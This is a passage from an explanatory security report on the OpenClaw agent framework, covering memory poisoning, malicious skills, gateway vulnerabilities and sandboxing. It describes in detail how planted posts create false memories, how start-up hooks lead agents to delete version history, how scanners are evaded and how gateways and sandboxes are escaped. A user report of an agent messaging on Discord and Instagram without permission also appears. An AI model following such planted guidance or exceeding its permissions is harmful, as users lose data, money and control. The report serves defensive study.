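Persistence also makes a low success rate more dangerous. An injected instruction that works only during the current task does harm once. If it is saved to a memory file and the agent acts on it in one of every ten later sessions, the attacker can expect ten harmful sessions in the next hundred from one successful injection.

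PASB and *Agents of Chaos* each studied part of this process, while Zhang and colleagues studied all of it, from the agent reading the content, to saving it, to what happens in a later session.

### False memories from background runs

OpenClaw's heartbeat wakes the agent at regular intervals to check things such as an inbox or a news feed. In the 24 January 2026 version, which Zhang and colleagues tested, these checks ran by default in the same session as the user's conversation. The chat window showed nothing if the agent found nothing urgent, so the user could continue a conversation whose context contained posts or emails they had never seen.

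Zhang and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook, the social network for agents, and planted false posts that contained no commands. Three recommended software versions with known security flaws, three promoted fictional financial services with hidden weaknesses, and three cited academic papers that do not exist. Five OpenClaw agents with different personas, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts during heartbeat runs. The researchers then gave the agents related tasks and counted how often they recommended the flawed software or services or cited the fake papers.

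In the first experiment, the task came immediately afterwards in the same session. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, the share of misled answers ranged from 16.7 percent for the sceptical persona to 61.1 percent for the bold one. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the moderator's status, and an attacker can easily create that agreement by opening several accounts.

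The next two experiments tested whether the false claim lasted. After some ordinary conversation, the user asked the agent to save what it had learned, in one of four ways, or made no such request. The researchers then started a new session and gave the agent the task in it. In one experiment the heartbeat directed the agent to the false post, and in the other the agent browsed a feed in which one of 20 posts was false. The table gives the average results when the agent could not search the web during the final task.

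| User's request to save | One post: saved | One post: misled later | 1 in 20 posts: saved | 1 in 20 posts: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Review everything and save it to MEMORY.md | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

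In the first row, the control, the agents had saved nothing and never chose the bad option in a new session, so the memory file explains the later errors. The attack therefore depended on the user asking the agent to save something, though the user never had to mention the false post.

The right-hand columns are the better guide to ordinary use, and their rates are much lower. These rates are imprecise because each row has only 45 runs (five agents in nine scenarios), so 17.8 percent is eight runs. Optional web search reduced that rate to 11.1 percent, and the 75.6 percent rate in the single-post experiment to 42.2 percent. The agents did not always search or believe what they found.

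Like the third web page in ClawSafety, the posts deceived the agent without giving it commands, so a filter that looks for commands would miss them. Once the agent has saved the claim to memory, the claim appears in later sessions as something the agent already knew.

Zhang and colleagues tested one small model, and a stronger one might check more carefully. In February 2026, after their study, someone proposed a change to OpenClaw that would remove uneventful heartbeat runs from the session's history. The researchers argue that the change would leave the shared session in place. They suggest but did not test separate sessions for background runs, a recorded source for each memory, and stricter checks before the agent relies on it. A separate session would not help much if the background run could still write to the same memory files.

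### Guidance planted when the agent starts

An attacker can also use a skill's hooks to influence later sessions without getting the agent to edit a file. A hook is code that OpenClaw runs at a set moment. One that runs when the agent starts can add further guidance files to the context before the user types anything. *Trojan's Whisper* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found 134 popular skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill registry, that used hooks for legitimate purposes.

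The researchers wrote 26 malicious skills that used this hook. The guidance in them presented a harmful action as good practice rather than commanding it directly. One skill described the folders that hold a project's version history as temporary clutter. When the user later made a vague request to free some disk space, the agent interpreted it using the skill's description and deleted the folders.

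Liu and colleagues installed the 26 skills on OpenClaw version 2026.3.12, in an invented programmer's home folder with fake keys, projects and notes. They tried two ordinary requests per skill on each of six models, for a total of 312 runs, or 52 per model. The abstract reports success rates from 16.0 to 64.2 percent, while the introduction reports 78 requests and rates of up to 89 percent. The abstract's figures fit the described experiment better, but neither 16.0 nor 64.2 percent of 52 is a whole number of runs, so these rates may be averages across types of attack.

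What counted as success also differed greatly between skills. For ten, the agent had to run a harmful command. For eight, it only had to give unsafe advice, and for the other eight it had to insert advertising or similar text into its answer. The overall rate therefore overstates how often the agents damaged anything.

The comparison with normal behaviour is weak too. The researchers ran the requests without the malicious guidance on only one model, DeepSeek-V3, and still recorded a score of 0.5 for attacks that establish lasting access. If that is a fraction, half of those runs counted as successes without any attack. The deleted version history is more convincing, because the folders appear in the guidance but not in the user's request.

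DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most vulnerable of the six models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most resistant. In LivePI, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed more often than any other model. A model that resists commands in a to-do file may not resist bad advice in its own start-up files, and the reverse seems to hold as well.

### Skills as a supply chain

Skills create a supply chain similar to the one for software packages, in which programmers have long relied on code from strangers and attackers have published harmful packages. The user, or the agent acting for them, downloads a skill from ClawHub or another source. The skill's instructions are in a file called SKILL.md. The agent normally sees a short description of each installed skill and loads the full instructions when the description seems relevant to a task. Those instructions can tell it to read files, run commands, contact outside services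 or change its own memory.

An ordinary malicious package has to contain harmful code, which usually runs when someone installs the package or another program loads it. A skill can do harm without containing any code, because the agent can write the command after reading the instructions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) surveyed 31,132 skills and found that 88.5 percent contained only instructions. The potential harm also depends on the installation. Xiong and Zhang (2026) point out in *After the Party* that identical skill text can have different powers on different machines, because the operator decides which tools the agent has.

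So far, most real attackers have used skills as bait for familiar malware, much like the harmful repository in LivePI. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classifies 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub's public repositories. Of these, 607 (86.3 percent) contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. A few came closer to Liu and colleagues' attack by redefining the agent's identity and goals.

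The largest known campaign, ClawHavoc, followed the common pattern. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, server keys and cryptocurrency wallets. At the time, publishing a skill required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old.

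### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone could exploit, such as careless handling of a password, but its author may be honest, whereas a malicious skill is written to cause harm. News reports about "dangerous skills" often mix the two, although vulnerable skills are far more common.

Wang and colleagues, citing the network company Cisco, report that 26 percent of about 31,000 public skills had at least one vulnerability. These figures match *Agent Skills in the Wild*, which reported a rate of 26.1 percent. That study used automated detection on skills from two other catalogues, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, so the figure does not measure ClawHub. It also does not mean that a quarter of skills are attacks.

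Counts of malicious skills vary widely. The security firm Koi audited ClawHub in early 2026 and later raised its count from 341 to 824 (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, *ClawHub Security Signals*, 2026). Another security firm, Antiy, attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *ClawdPwned* describes an audit of public skills against a standard list of AI risks. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats from agent skills, describes a scan of an old copy of the registry in which researchers confirmed malicious skills by hand. *ClawHub Security Signals* reports the registry's own automated verdicts.

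| Date in 2026 | Count by | Skills examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) |
| 5 February | Antiy | Not stated | At least 1,184 |
| Not stated | *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 (1.9%), "likely" |
| Published in May | *Technical Report* | Old copy of ClawHub | 76 |
| 31 May | Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 (0.3%) |

The 76 skills are a minimum, because the researchers did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. They also counted copies of the same skill separately. The 206 were still in the registry's latest public data on 31 May, so the figure excludes any that ClawHub had removed by then, which may be why it is lower than the 703 in *MalSkillBench*.

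Two papers report that roughly 20 percent of skills on ClawHub are malicious, but their counts differ. *SkillGate* (2026) reports 1,184 malicious skills, and *SKILLLITE* (2026), citing Cisco, reports more than 800. Those counts imply totals of about 5,900 and 4,000 skills on the registry. Both could be right, because ClawHub was growing quickly and the counts may come from different days. By 20 March it had 33,399 listings, of which 1,184 would be 3.5 percent. The 20 percent figure therefore describes a few weeks in early 2026, not the current rate.

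*SKILLLITE* also cites a broader study that found far fewer malicious skills. Researchers examined 98,380 skills from several registries and confirmed 157 (0.16 percent) as malicious from their behaviour. That method produces few false alarms but can miss a skill that does nothing harmful during the test. These counts don't measure how many people installed a malicious skill, which matters more to users than the share of listed skills that are malicious.

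### What scanning, review and signing miss

By the end of May 2026, ClawHub was checking skills automatically before listing them. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, describe the process. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, looked for known malware. A second scanner looked for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector checked whether the instructions would give the skill too much power or conceal what they do. A language model then used these results and information about the publisher to rate the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

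The scanners rarely flag the same skills. Of the flagged skills, 81.9 percent were flagged by only one scanner. VirusTotal flagged 72.8 percent of the skills that ClawHub rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8 percent. Koc and colleagues reasonably attribute this to what each tool inspects, since malware is usually in bundled code and excessive power is in the instructions. None of the three observes what an agent does with the skill. A scan may also miss a later change, for example if the skill has the agent follow instructions on a web page that its author can edit after approval.

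ClawHub rated 37.8 percent of skills suspicious, including one by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The rating means users should look more closely at a skill, but they can easily ignore a warning that appears on more than a third of the catalogue.

Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners on ClawHub with human judgement. Two people with security experience examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided which needed human review. The best scanner, based on a language model, caught 61 percent of those. VirusTotal caught 25 percent and the pattern scanner 22 percent. The reviewers would still have flagged about 24 percent of the skills that no scanner had flagged. "Needs review" is a much lower bar than "malicious", but the results show that a clean scan is weak evidence of safety. The percentages may not hold for the whole registry, because the sample came from only 276 skills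 whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March.

Scanners do worse against skills written to evade them. A pattern scanner and a two-stage classifier each caught one of Liu and colleagues' 26 skills, and an open-source filter caught none. A commercial vetting service gave the ten most dangerous skills an average risk score of 19.75 out of 100, but scored a legitimate self-improvement skill at 100. Liu and colleagues had refined their skills until a language model reviewer judged them harmless, so the test partly selected for skills that evade detection, though a real attacker could refine skills the same way.

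Human review could catch some of these, but there is little sign of it on ClawHub. In June 2026, 77.9 percent of listings had no stars or comments, and text in 85.1 percent of readable skills suggested sensitive abilities, most often running shell commands or using the network. Download counts can't replace review, because the ClawHavoc attackers inflated theirs.

Signing would let users verify who published a skill and that nobody had altered it since. If publishers had to prove their identity, it would also help against imitation. But a signed skill can still be unsafe, since malicious publishers can sign too. In the process that Koc and colleagues describe, signing was still a proposal.

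Xiong and Zhang published the most recent measurements of ClawHub's vetting in September 2026, using data from June and July. Almost every listing (99.5 percent) had at least one automated review result, so vetting had improved considerably since February. It still relied mainly on tools that disagreed with each other. It had also become harder to check from outside, because the public archive of skill files had gone offline and the site no longer showed the text of comments. In May, OpenClaw warned on its *Security Audits* page that an audit is "not a guarantee that a release is risk-free". Its *Moderation and Account Safety* page describes user reports and holds on suspect releases as further protection, but a report usually comes after someone has noticed a problem.

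### Read-only instruction files

An operator can make files that hold standing instructions read-only, so that a misled agent cannot rewrite them. This works only if the agent cannot undo the restriction, and an agent with an unsandboxed shell under the user's own account usually can. Read-only access suits AGENTS.md and SOUL.md, which rarely need to change, but it also prevents the agent from updating its own persona.

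Memory files are harder to protect because the agent has to write to them. The false posts in Zhang and colleagues' experiments reached later sessions through ordinary notes, so locking the other files would not have stopped them. The operator could require approval for each new memory, but a user who approves a dozen notes a day may stop reading them. Even a user who reads them may miss a false recommendation for a software version, because it looks like any other note. Recording where each memory came from would at least let the user, or a later check, treat a claim from a social network differently from the user's own words.

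Making files read-only also doesn't stop a malicious skill's start-up hook, which adds its guidance to the context without changing any existing file. The user has to remove the skill, then check the memory files for anything the agent saved while the skill was installed.

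## Flaws in the framework's own code

A hostile email or a false note in a memory file does nothing until the model acts on it. An attacker can also bypass the model by exploiting a mistake in OpenClaw's own code, such as a missing login check, and this can work even if the model never obeys strangers.

Most large programs have such flaws, but they are especially serious in OpenClaw because whoever controls the gateway controls every tool and stored credential. An attacker with the operator's access can tell the agent to search the user's mail, or can run shell commands without involving the model. The attacker can also change the gateway's settings so that commands run without human approval and outside a sandbox. Li and colleagues argue that risk depends both on the model and on how a framework allocates authority and exposes its interfaces.

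Code flaws are also more predictable than prompt injection. An injected instruction may work in 2 percent of attempts against a good model, while an attack that exploits a missing login check usually works every time, on every installation with the same version and settings. But developers can remove a code flaw completely with an update, and the flaw then endangers only people who have not updated. Nobody knows how to remove prompt injection completely.

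### A leaked access token

OpenClaw's Control UI is a web page where the operator manages the gateway. Once the operator has logged in, the page identifies itself to the gateway with an access token, which works like a password. Mav Levin, a researcher at the security company depthfirst, found a way for another website to steal that token. The flaw, listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-25253, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 (The Hacker News, 2026).

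The flaw had two causes. The Control UI accepted a gateway address from a link, then automatically connected and sent the stored token without checking the address. The gateway also did not check which website an incoming connection came from.

An attacker could steal the token within milliseconds of an operator clicking a malicious link. The token carried permission to change settings and manage approvals, so the attacker could turn off confirmation prompts, move shell commands from their container to the host, and run any command there. Version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January 2026, fixed the flaw.

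Listening only on the loopback address, which other computers cannot reach, did not protect the gateway. The operator's browser runs on the same computer and executes scripts from whatever website the operator visits. In his advisory, Steinberger described the browser as the bridge between the attacker and the gateway.

Levin told The Hacker News that OpenClaw's sandbox and other safeguards were designed to contain a model that had gone wrong, for example after a prompt injection. He said they don't stop this attack or limit the damage, though users might expect them to. The sandbox restricts commands that the model proposes, but the attacker was using the operator's own interface, which can turn the sandbox off.

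Restrictions that the gateway cannot change, such as running it on a separate computer with no personal files or accounts, would still have limited the damage. In February, Microsoft's security researchers recommended using a dedicated virtual machine or physical computer with access only to non-sensitive data.

### Misplaced trust in local connections

In February 2026, the company Oasis Security found another way for a website to take over the gateway and named the attack ClawJacked. The gateway relaxed several checks for connections from its own computer, as if only the owner could make them, but a script on a web page can make them too. Browsers restrict ordinary requests from one site to another, but they don't block WebSockets, the long-lasting connections that the gateway uses.

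The Hacker News (2026) describes two relaxed checks that made the attack possible. The gateway did not limit wrong password guesses from the local machine, and it approved new local devices without asking the user. A malicious page could therefore guess the password and register itself as a trusted device without the user noticing. The attacker could then give the agent orders, copy the configuration and read the logs. According to TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw*, the attacker could also control any connected device.

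At an assumed 100 guesses per second, a script could try 10,000 common passwords in 100 seconds, but it would have no realistic chance of guessing a long random one.

OpenClaw's developers released a fix, version 2026.2.25, less than 24 hours after Oasis reported the problem. They fixed related flaws twice more in March. Version 2026.3.11 fixed a flaw in installations behind a proxy, a server that logs users in and forwards their connections. A malicious page could connect through the proxy and inherit the user's identity, according to *The patch shipped today. 40,000 instances are still exposed* (2026) in SOUL.md, a newsletter about OpenClaw. Version 2026.3.31 fixed a flaw, described in GCVE's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026), that let attackers avoid the limit on password guesses by presenting fake device tokens. The GCVE record lists no known exploitation of that flaw.

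The gateway offers several ways to log in, and each needs the same protections. The March fixes suggest that the developers were securing them one at a time.

### Gateways open to the internet

If the gateway accepts connections from the internet, an attacker can connect to it directly, without luring anyone to a web page. Some operators open it deliberately to reach their agent from elsewhere, and others open it by mistake.

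MITRE reports that on 25 January 2026 a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces on the public internet. The researcher read credentials for connected applications from the configuration file. The researcher also gained administrator rights inside the agent's container by giving the agent instructions through the chat interface. The interface treated anyone who could reach it as the operator, so the instructions didn't need clever wording.

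SecurityWeek (2026) reported that Censys, a company that scans the public internet for reachable computers and services, had identified 21,639 exposed instances as of 31 January, a much higher count than six days earlier. Most of the difference probably comes from the method, since an internet-wide scan finds far more than one researcher's search.

In mid-February, the security company SecurityScorecard warned of tens of thousands of misconfigured instances, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*. On 12 March, the SOUL.md newsletter put the number at 40,000. AISLE, a company that finds software flaws, cites security researchers who counted more than 42,000, 93 percent of them supposedly exploitable because of default settings.

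None of these figures is a count of victims. A scan can show that something at a public address responds like OpenClaw, but that response alone does not show whether a stranger could log in. A scan may also count one installation twice if its address changes, and it can miss installations behind a proxy. The newsletter's headline could also mislead, because the flaw fixed that day affected only gateways in one proxy mode, not all 40,000.

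### Code flaws combined with prompt injection

The exposed interfaces were one of four cases that MITRE examined in an investigation published on 9 February 2026. Another was the leaked access token. The other two relied on the model:

- A researcher published a skill with a hidden malicious instruction and exploited weaknesses in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy. It reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
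- The security company HiddenLayer built the web page with imitation control tokens mentioned earlier. The script that the agent ran also added lasting instructions to future system prompts, so the attacker could keep sending new commands from a remote server.

From these cases, MITRE concluded that the most dangerous attacks on such agents may come more from abuse of trust, configuration and autonomy than from low-level bugs alone. The leaked-token case supports this, since the attacker did most of the damage through ordinary settings that worked as designed. But the investigation covered only four prominent cases, at least three of them by researchers, so it does not show which kind of attack is most common.

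MITRE also identified seven attack techniques that it called new and unique to OpenClaw. "Unique" is probably too strong, because MITRE describes all the techniques in the same document as already demonstrated or used elsewhere. It lists countermeasures for most of them, such as human approval or a ban on tool calls prompted by untrusted data. But it lists countermeasures as still under investigation for escaping to the host and changing the agent's configuration, both of which an attacker could do with the leaked token.

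A code flaw can also give an attacker a new place to inject instructions. Before OpenClaw version 2026.2.13, anyone who could reach an exposed gateway could write text into its log files, which the agent might then treat as troubleshooting advice. Eye Security, which described the flaw, did not expect "instant takeover", because the model would still have to follow the injected text.

The reverse can happen too, when injection gives an attacker access to a code flaw. The April 2026 flaw in OpenClaw's gateway tool worked this way. The security company Snyk classes it as a weakness in access control.

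### Where researchers found the flaws

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 security advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 by the part of the system affected. An advisory is a notice describing a vulnerability and usually the versions it affects.

| Where the flaw was | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
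| Messages from channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for shell commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Handling of tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox container | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider and links between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high. Only 11 advisories concerned the text that reaches the model. OpenClaw's developers do not count a misled model alone as a vulnerability, so most successful prompt injections would never become advisories, and the low count is not evidence that they are rare or harmless.

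Many of the channel flaws came from identifying senders by a name they could change. If an operator allowed only a colleague called Alice to message the agent through Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, OpenClaw accepted any sender whose display name or permanent account identifier matched the allowlist. Anyone on the service could therefore gain access by changing their display name to "alice". *Agents of Chaos* also describes an attack that used a copied display name, but that attack relied on the model accepting the name, whereas this one bypassed the gateway's own check.

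Telegram had a similar problem, because people can give up a username and someone else can claim it. In the researchers' February data, 13 of the 35 channel advisories involved names that users could change. The affected services also included Discord, Google Chat and iMessage. The developers fixed the Nextcloud and Telegram flaws by removing the comparison with names. They also provided a repair tool that replaces Telegram usernames in existing settings with permanent account numbers.

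Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repetition to how OpenClaw's contributors built the channels. Each channel had its own code for checking senders, instead of a shared function that developers could write and review once. The researchers see the same pattern throughout the system, where each part has its own rules for what to trust.

This lets an attacker combine flaws that seem moderate individually. The researchers describe three advisories, each rated moderate or high, whose flaws together form a complete path from a model's tool call to running commands on the host without logging in. Part of that path repeats the mistake behind the leaked token. In two other places, OpenClaw's code accepted a gateway address from whoever called it and sent the access token there. One was a tool, so a misled model could have given away the token. The fix for the other made the code ignore the supplied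 address and use the configured one.

### What users and developers reported

Advisories leave out many problems that come from how people set up and use the software. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) looks for these problems on Reddit and in OpenClaw's GitHub issue tracker. The researchers collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026. Two language models selected 1,218 posts that might concern security, and human reviewers kept 162 of them. The reviewers also kept 180 of 358 GitHub issues that had a security label.

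They then assigned each report one or more weakness types from a standard catalogue, which produced 521 instances. Access control was the largest group, with 184 instances (35.3 percent), followed by exposure of sensitive data (18.4 percent) and injection (16.7 percent). "Injection" here includes ordinary failures to check input as well as prompt injection.

Some reports describe harm without an attacker. One user wrote that the agent had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another found that the agent had been stuck in a loop overnight and had used about two million tokens in six hours.

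The researchers did not verify that anyone could exploit the reported weaknesses, so the percentages describe what people complained about. Reddit posts also count for more than GitHub issues, because a post often lists several worries about one installation. The 162 posts produced 329 instances, about two each, while the 180 issues produced 192.

The language models may have missed some relevant posts. The researchers checked several hundred discarded posts by hand and found none that were relevant. But the models discarded about 24,000 posts, so if even half a percent of those were relevant, the models would have missed 120, compared with the 162 they kept.

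Even so, the study and the advisories both suggest that access control is OpenClaw's most common security problem. Reddit users seem to agree. Of the 543 pieces of security advice that Akhond and colleagues extracted from comments, 27 percent recommended restricting access, for instance by giving the agent a GitHub token that only lets it propose code changes.

### Recurring causes in the Trail of Bits audit

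In September 2026, OpenClaw announced that the security company Trail of Bits had completed a broad audit. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the announcement, the auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which two were high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. The developers fixed everything that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, the latter from a release line with longer support.

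According to the summary, the auditors kept finding the same kinds of mistake:

- **Lost permissions.** The limits on a request did not always carry over when the agent handled it in several steps. For example, a colleague who may only read files might ask for something that leads to a second operation, which then runs without the colleague's restrictions.
- **Several names for one thing.** OpenClaw sometimes used different internal names for the same entity. A rule that blocks one name may not block another.
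- **A check on one thing and an action on another.** The code approved a resource or action that differed from the one it later used.
- **Access that outlasts its removal.** A long-running task could keep permissions that the operator had since withdrawn. This matters for an agent whose runs can last for many hours.

These mistakes resemble the pattern Suwansathit and colleagues had described in April. When many parts of a program check permissions separately, each check has to be based on who made the original request and what that person is currently allowed to do.

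The audit was part of a programme in which OpenAI and Trail of Bits use AI tools to search for flaws. Security engineers review the findings before a project's developers see them, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. OpenAI is not neutral, since it supports OpenClaw and employs Steinberger, though it did not do the review alone. Trail of Bits offers selected projects one week of an engineer's time. That is short for a program of OpenClaw's size, so the 24 flaws are best seen as a minimum.

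### Poor code or close scrutiny

Hundreds of advisories in a few months could mean that OpenClaw is badly written, or that an unusual number of people are looking for flaws in it.

In a post on the OpenClaw blog, *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger emphasises the scrutiny the project has received. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, it received 1,309 security reports. The developers published 535 as advisories and closed 746 (57 percent) as invalid. Reports marked "critical" were less reliable, with 95 of 109 (87 percent) closed as invalid. Some described only the agent running commands, which it is designed to do.

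Other projects also receive many invalid reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analysed 34 reports from a project that used Anthropic's AI models to find flaws. He concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is 56 percent, almost the same share as for OpenClaw, though the sample is much smaller.

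OpenClaw's fame attracts people who look for flaws. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), one maintainer describes contributors who ran automated systems that were "just mining everything for issues". A company can also use its discoveries as advertising, as AISLE did when it promoted itself as the leading source of OpenClaw disclosures, with about one in five of the advisories published at the time.

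However, scrutiny only reveals existing flaws. The 535 published advisories amount to almost five a day, not counting reports the developers considered invalid. The developers judged validity by their own trust model, which excludes attacks between people who share a gateway, so someone with a different view of what OpenClaw should protect might accept more of the reports.

Ordinary care could also have prevented some of the mistakes. Limits on password guesses are a standard precaution, and chat services document which account details users can change. The developers had an automated test confirming that the allowlist accepted Telegram usernames, and they later reversed it to confirm that OpenClaw rejects them. Endor Labs, which found six flaws published in February, reported that several existed because validation was missing at every stage. Steinberger acknowledges real errors in login,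 permissions and approvals.

Convenience was part of the reason for these flaws. According to GitHub's interview, users complained when restrictions on the workspace were tightened, but looser restrictions risked security incidents. Accepting a username instead of a long account number is a similar compromise.

The code seems to have improved since then. The advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues studied appeared at about 12.5 a day in late February and 5.4 a day from March to mid-April. This agrees with Steinberger's claim that reports were declining, although researchers may also have lost interest. The September audit is better evidence, because paid professional reviewers looked for critical flaws and found none.

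OpenClaw's 24 confirmed flaws were not unusual for the audit programme, which had found 2,055 issues in 72 codebases by early November 2026, an average of about 29 each. The comparison is rough because the codebases differ in size and an "issue" may be less serious than a confirmed vulnerability.

Advisory counts are therefore a poor way to choose between frameworks. A smaller rival with ten advisories might have better code, or fewer people might have examined it.

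## Sandboxing: where tool calls run and what they can touch

A sandbox limits the damage when a model follows a stranger's instruction, which no update can rule out. A command inside the sandbox can reach only the files, processes and network connections that the operator has allowed. These limits are the same whether the command came from a hostile email, a malicious skill or the model's own mistake.

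### How a sandbox confines a command

A program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the disk and the network hardware. Normally the kernel checks that the user's account has permission and then carries out the request. For a program in a sandbox, the kernel applies further limits.

The kernel can give the program its own view of the file system, in which most of the computer's folders do not exist. A command in the sandbox that tries to read the user's keys will not find them in this view. The operator can mount a folder from the host, which adds it to the view, and can make it read-only.

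Linux divides an administrator's powers into several dozen rights, called capabilities, such as changing network settings or overriding file permissions. The kernel can also withhold these rights from a program, even one that runs as the administrator inside the sandbox. A separate setting stops the program from regaining them by starting a second program that normally runs with an administrator's rights.

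The operator can either disable network access or route it through a proxy that forwards requests to approved addresses and blocks the rest.

Every program that a sandboxed command starts inherits the sandbox's limits. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says the operating system enforces Claude Code's sandbox limits on each command and its child processes. A list of approved commands is weaker. IBM's penetration testers got past one because some approved commands could start other programs. For the same reason, OpenClaw's *Multiple folders for one agent* recommends mounts over path rules. A path rule in OpenClaw's own code can't cover a shell command that opens the file directly, whereas a read-only mount applies to every process in the sandbox.

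OpenClaw normally builds its sandboxes with Docker, software for running containers. According to OpenClaw's *Docker backend* documentation of October 2026, a sandbox container has no network access by default, cannot change its own system files and has none of the administrator's capabilities. Commands run under an ordinary account and don't inherit the gateway's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys.

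### Containers, virtual machines and separate computers

A container is a group of processes that have their own view of the files and network but share the host's kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs the virtual machine and divides the real hardware between it and the host.

| Isolation | What it shares with the host | How an attacker could get out |
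|---|---|---|
| Container | Kernel, hardware and any mounted folders | A flaw in the kernel or container software, or a dangerous setting |
| Virtual machine | Hypervisor, hardware and any shared folders | A flaw in the hypervisor, or a dangerous setting |
| Separate computer | Usually the local network | A weakness in another machine on the network, or a stored login |

A container starts quickly and uses little memory, but a single kernel flaw may be enough to let an attacker reach the host. A virtual machine uses more memory but gives an attacker fewer ways to reach the host. On a Mac or Windows computer, Docker runs its Linux containers inside a virtual machine, so an attacker who escaped the container would still have to escape the virtual machine.

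Some software, such as gVisor, falls between a container and a virtual machine. gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel and handles most of the container's requests itself. The documentation for Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents on clusters of servers, explains how to run OpenClaw's gateway under gVisor.

Many sandbox escapes require no software flaw, because the operator has mounted something that gives access to the host. The best-known example is the Docker socket, the connection through which programs send Docker instructions. A command that can use the socket can have Docker create a new container with the host's entire disk mounted. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* warns that mounting the socket effectively gives the sandbox control of the host.

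In February 2026, Microsoft advised running the agent in a virtual machine or on a separate computer and giving it access only to non-sensitive data. Isolation can't replace the limit on data, because it protects only what stays on the main computer. If the user signs in to a personal mailbox on the separate computer, an injected instruction can make the agent read it just as easily there.

### Around the tool calls or around the whole agent

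A sandbox can surround only the agent's tool calls, or the gateway as well. These arrangements protect different things, although people use the word "sandbox" for both.

As of September 2026, shell commands and the file tools run inside OpenClaw's built-in sandbox, and the operator can add a sandboxed browser, according to OpenClaw's *What gets sandboxed*. The gateway runs outside the sandbox, so a command in the container cannot reach the gateway's passwords, channel connections or settings. But the sandbox does not protect against an attacker who takes over the gateway, as with the leaked access token.

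The gateway also keeps its own network connection, which it needs to send the context to the model. Private text that a tool reads in an offline container can therefore still reach a remote model provider. Messages to Telegram or WhatsApp leave through the gateway too, whatever the container's network setting.

When the whole agent is in a container or virtual machine, a compromised gateway is confined too. Docker published instructions for this arrangement, with OpenClaw and its gateway in one sandbox and a proxy controlling the network. United Nations University describes a similar platform for many users, in which each gets a workspace and OpenClaw runs inside a hardened container. The drawback is that the agent's commands run beside the gateway's credentials. An agent following an injected instruction can't easily reach the rest of the computer, but it may be able to read the keys for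 the model and the messaging accounts.

The two arrangements can be combined by running the gateway in one container and its tools in others, but doing this with Docker exposes the host. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, a reference for version 2026.6.9, a gateway in a Docker container starts the tool containers through the host's Docker socket. An attacker who takes over the gateway can therefore use the socket to reach the host. Running the gateway and Docker together inside a virtual machine avoids this problem, because the socket then controls only the Docker installation inside that machine.

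Bilrost's *Docker Sandbox*, the documentation of an independent project that installs OpenClaw, describes a different split. Most tools run in a container with no network, while web search, page fetching and GitHub commands run in another that has internet access. This stops a harmful program in the offline container from contacting its author. Data can still pass between the containers, because the results from both go to the same model. The model could read a private file in the offline container and include its text in a request from the connected one.

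OpenClaw can also send coding work to a temporary cloud machine. According to OpenClaw, the machine holds no lasting credentials for the model, GitHub or the cloud provider, and the credentials it receives for a job expire after ten minutes. It gets part of the conversation for each turn, while the gateway keeps the full transcript and forwards requests to the model. Hermes Agent similarly lets an operator run terminal, file and Python work elsewhere without moving its main process.

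### OpenClaw's sandbox settings

The table lists the main settings and their defaults in the October 2026 documentation.

| Setting | Choices | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Mode: which sessions run in a sandbox | Off, non-main, all | Off |
| Scope: how many sandboxes there are | One per agent, one per session, one shared by all | One per agent |
| Workspace access | None, read-only, read-write | None |
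| Container network | None, or a network the operator names | None |
| Backend: what runs the sandbox | Docker, Podman, SSH, OpenShell, Crabbox | Docker |

Most of these defaults are strict, but they have no effect while the mode is off.

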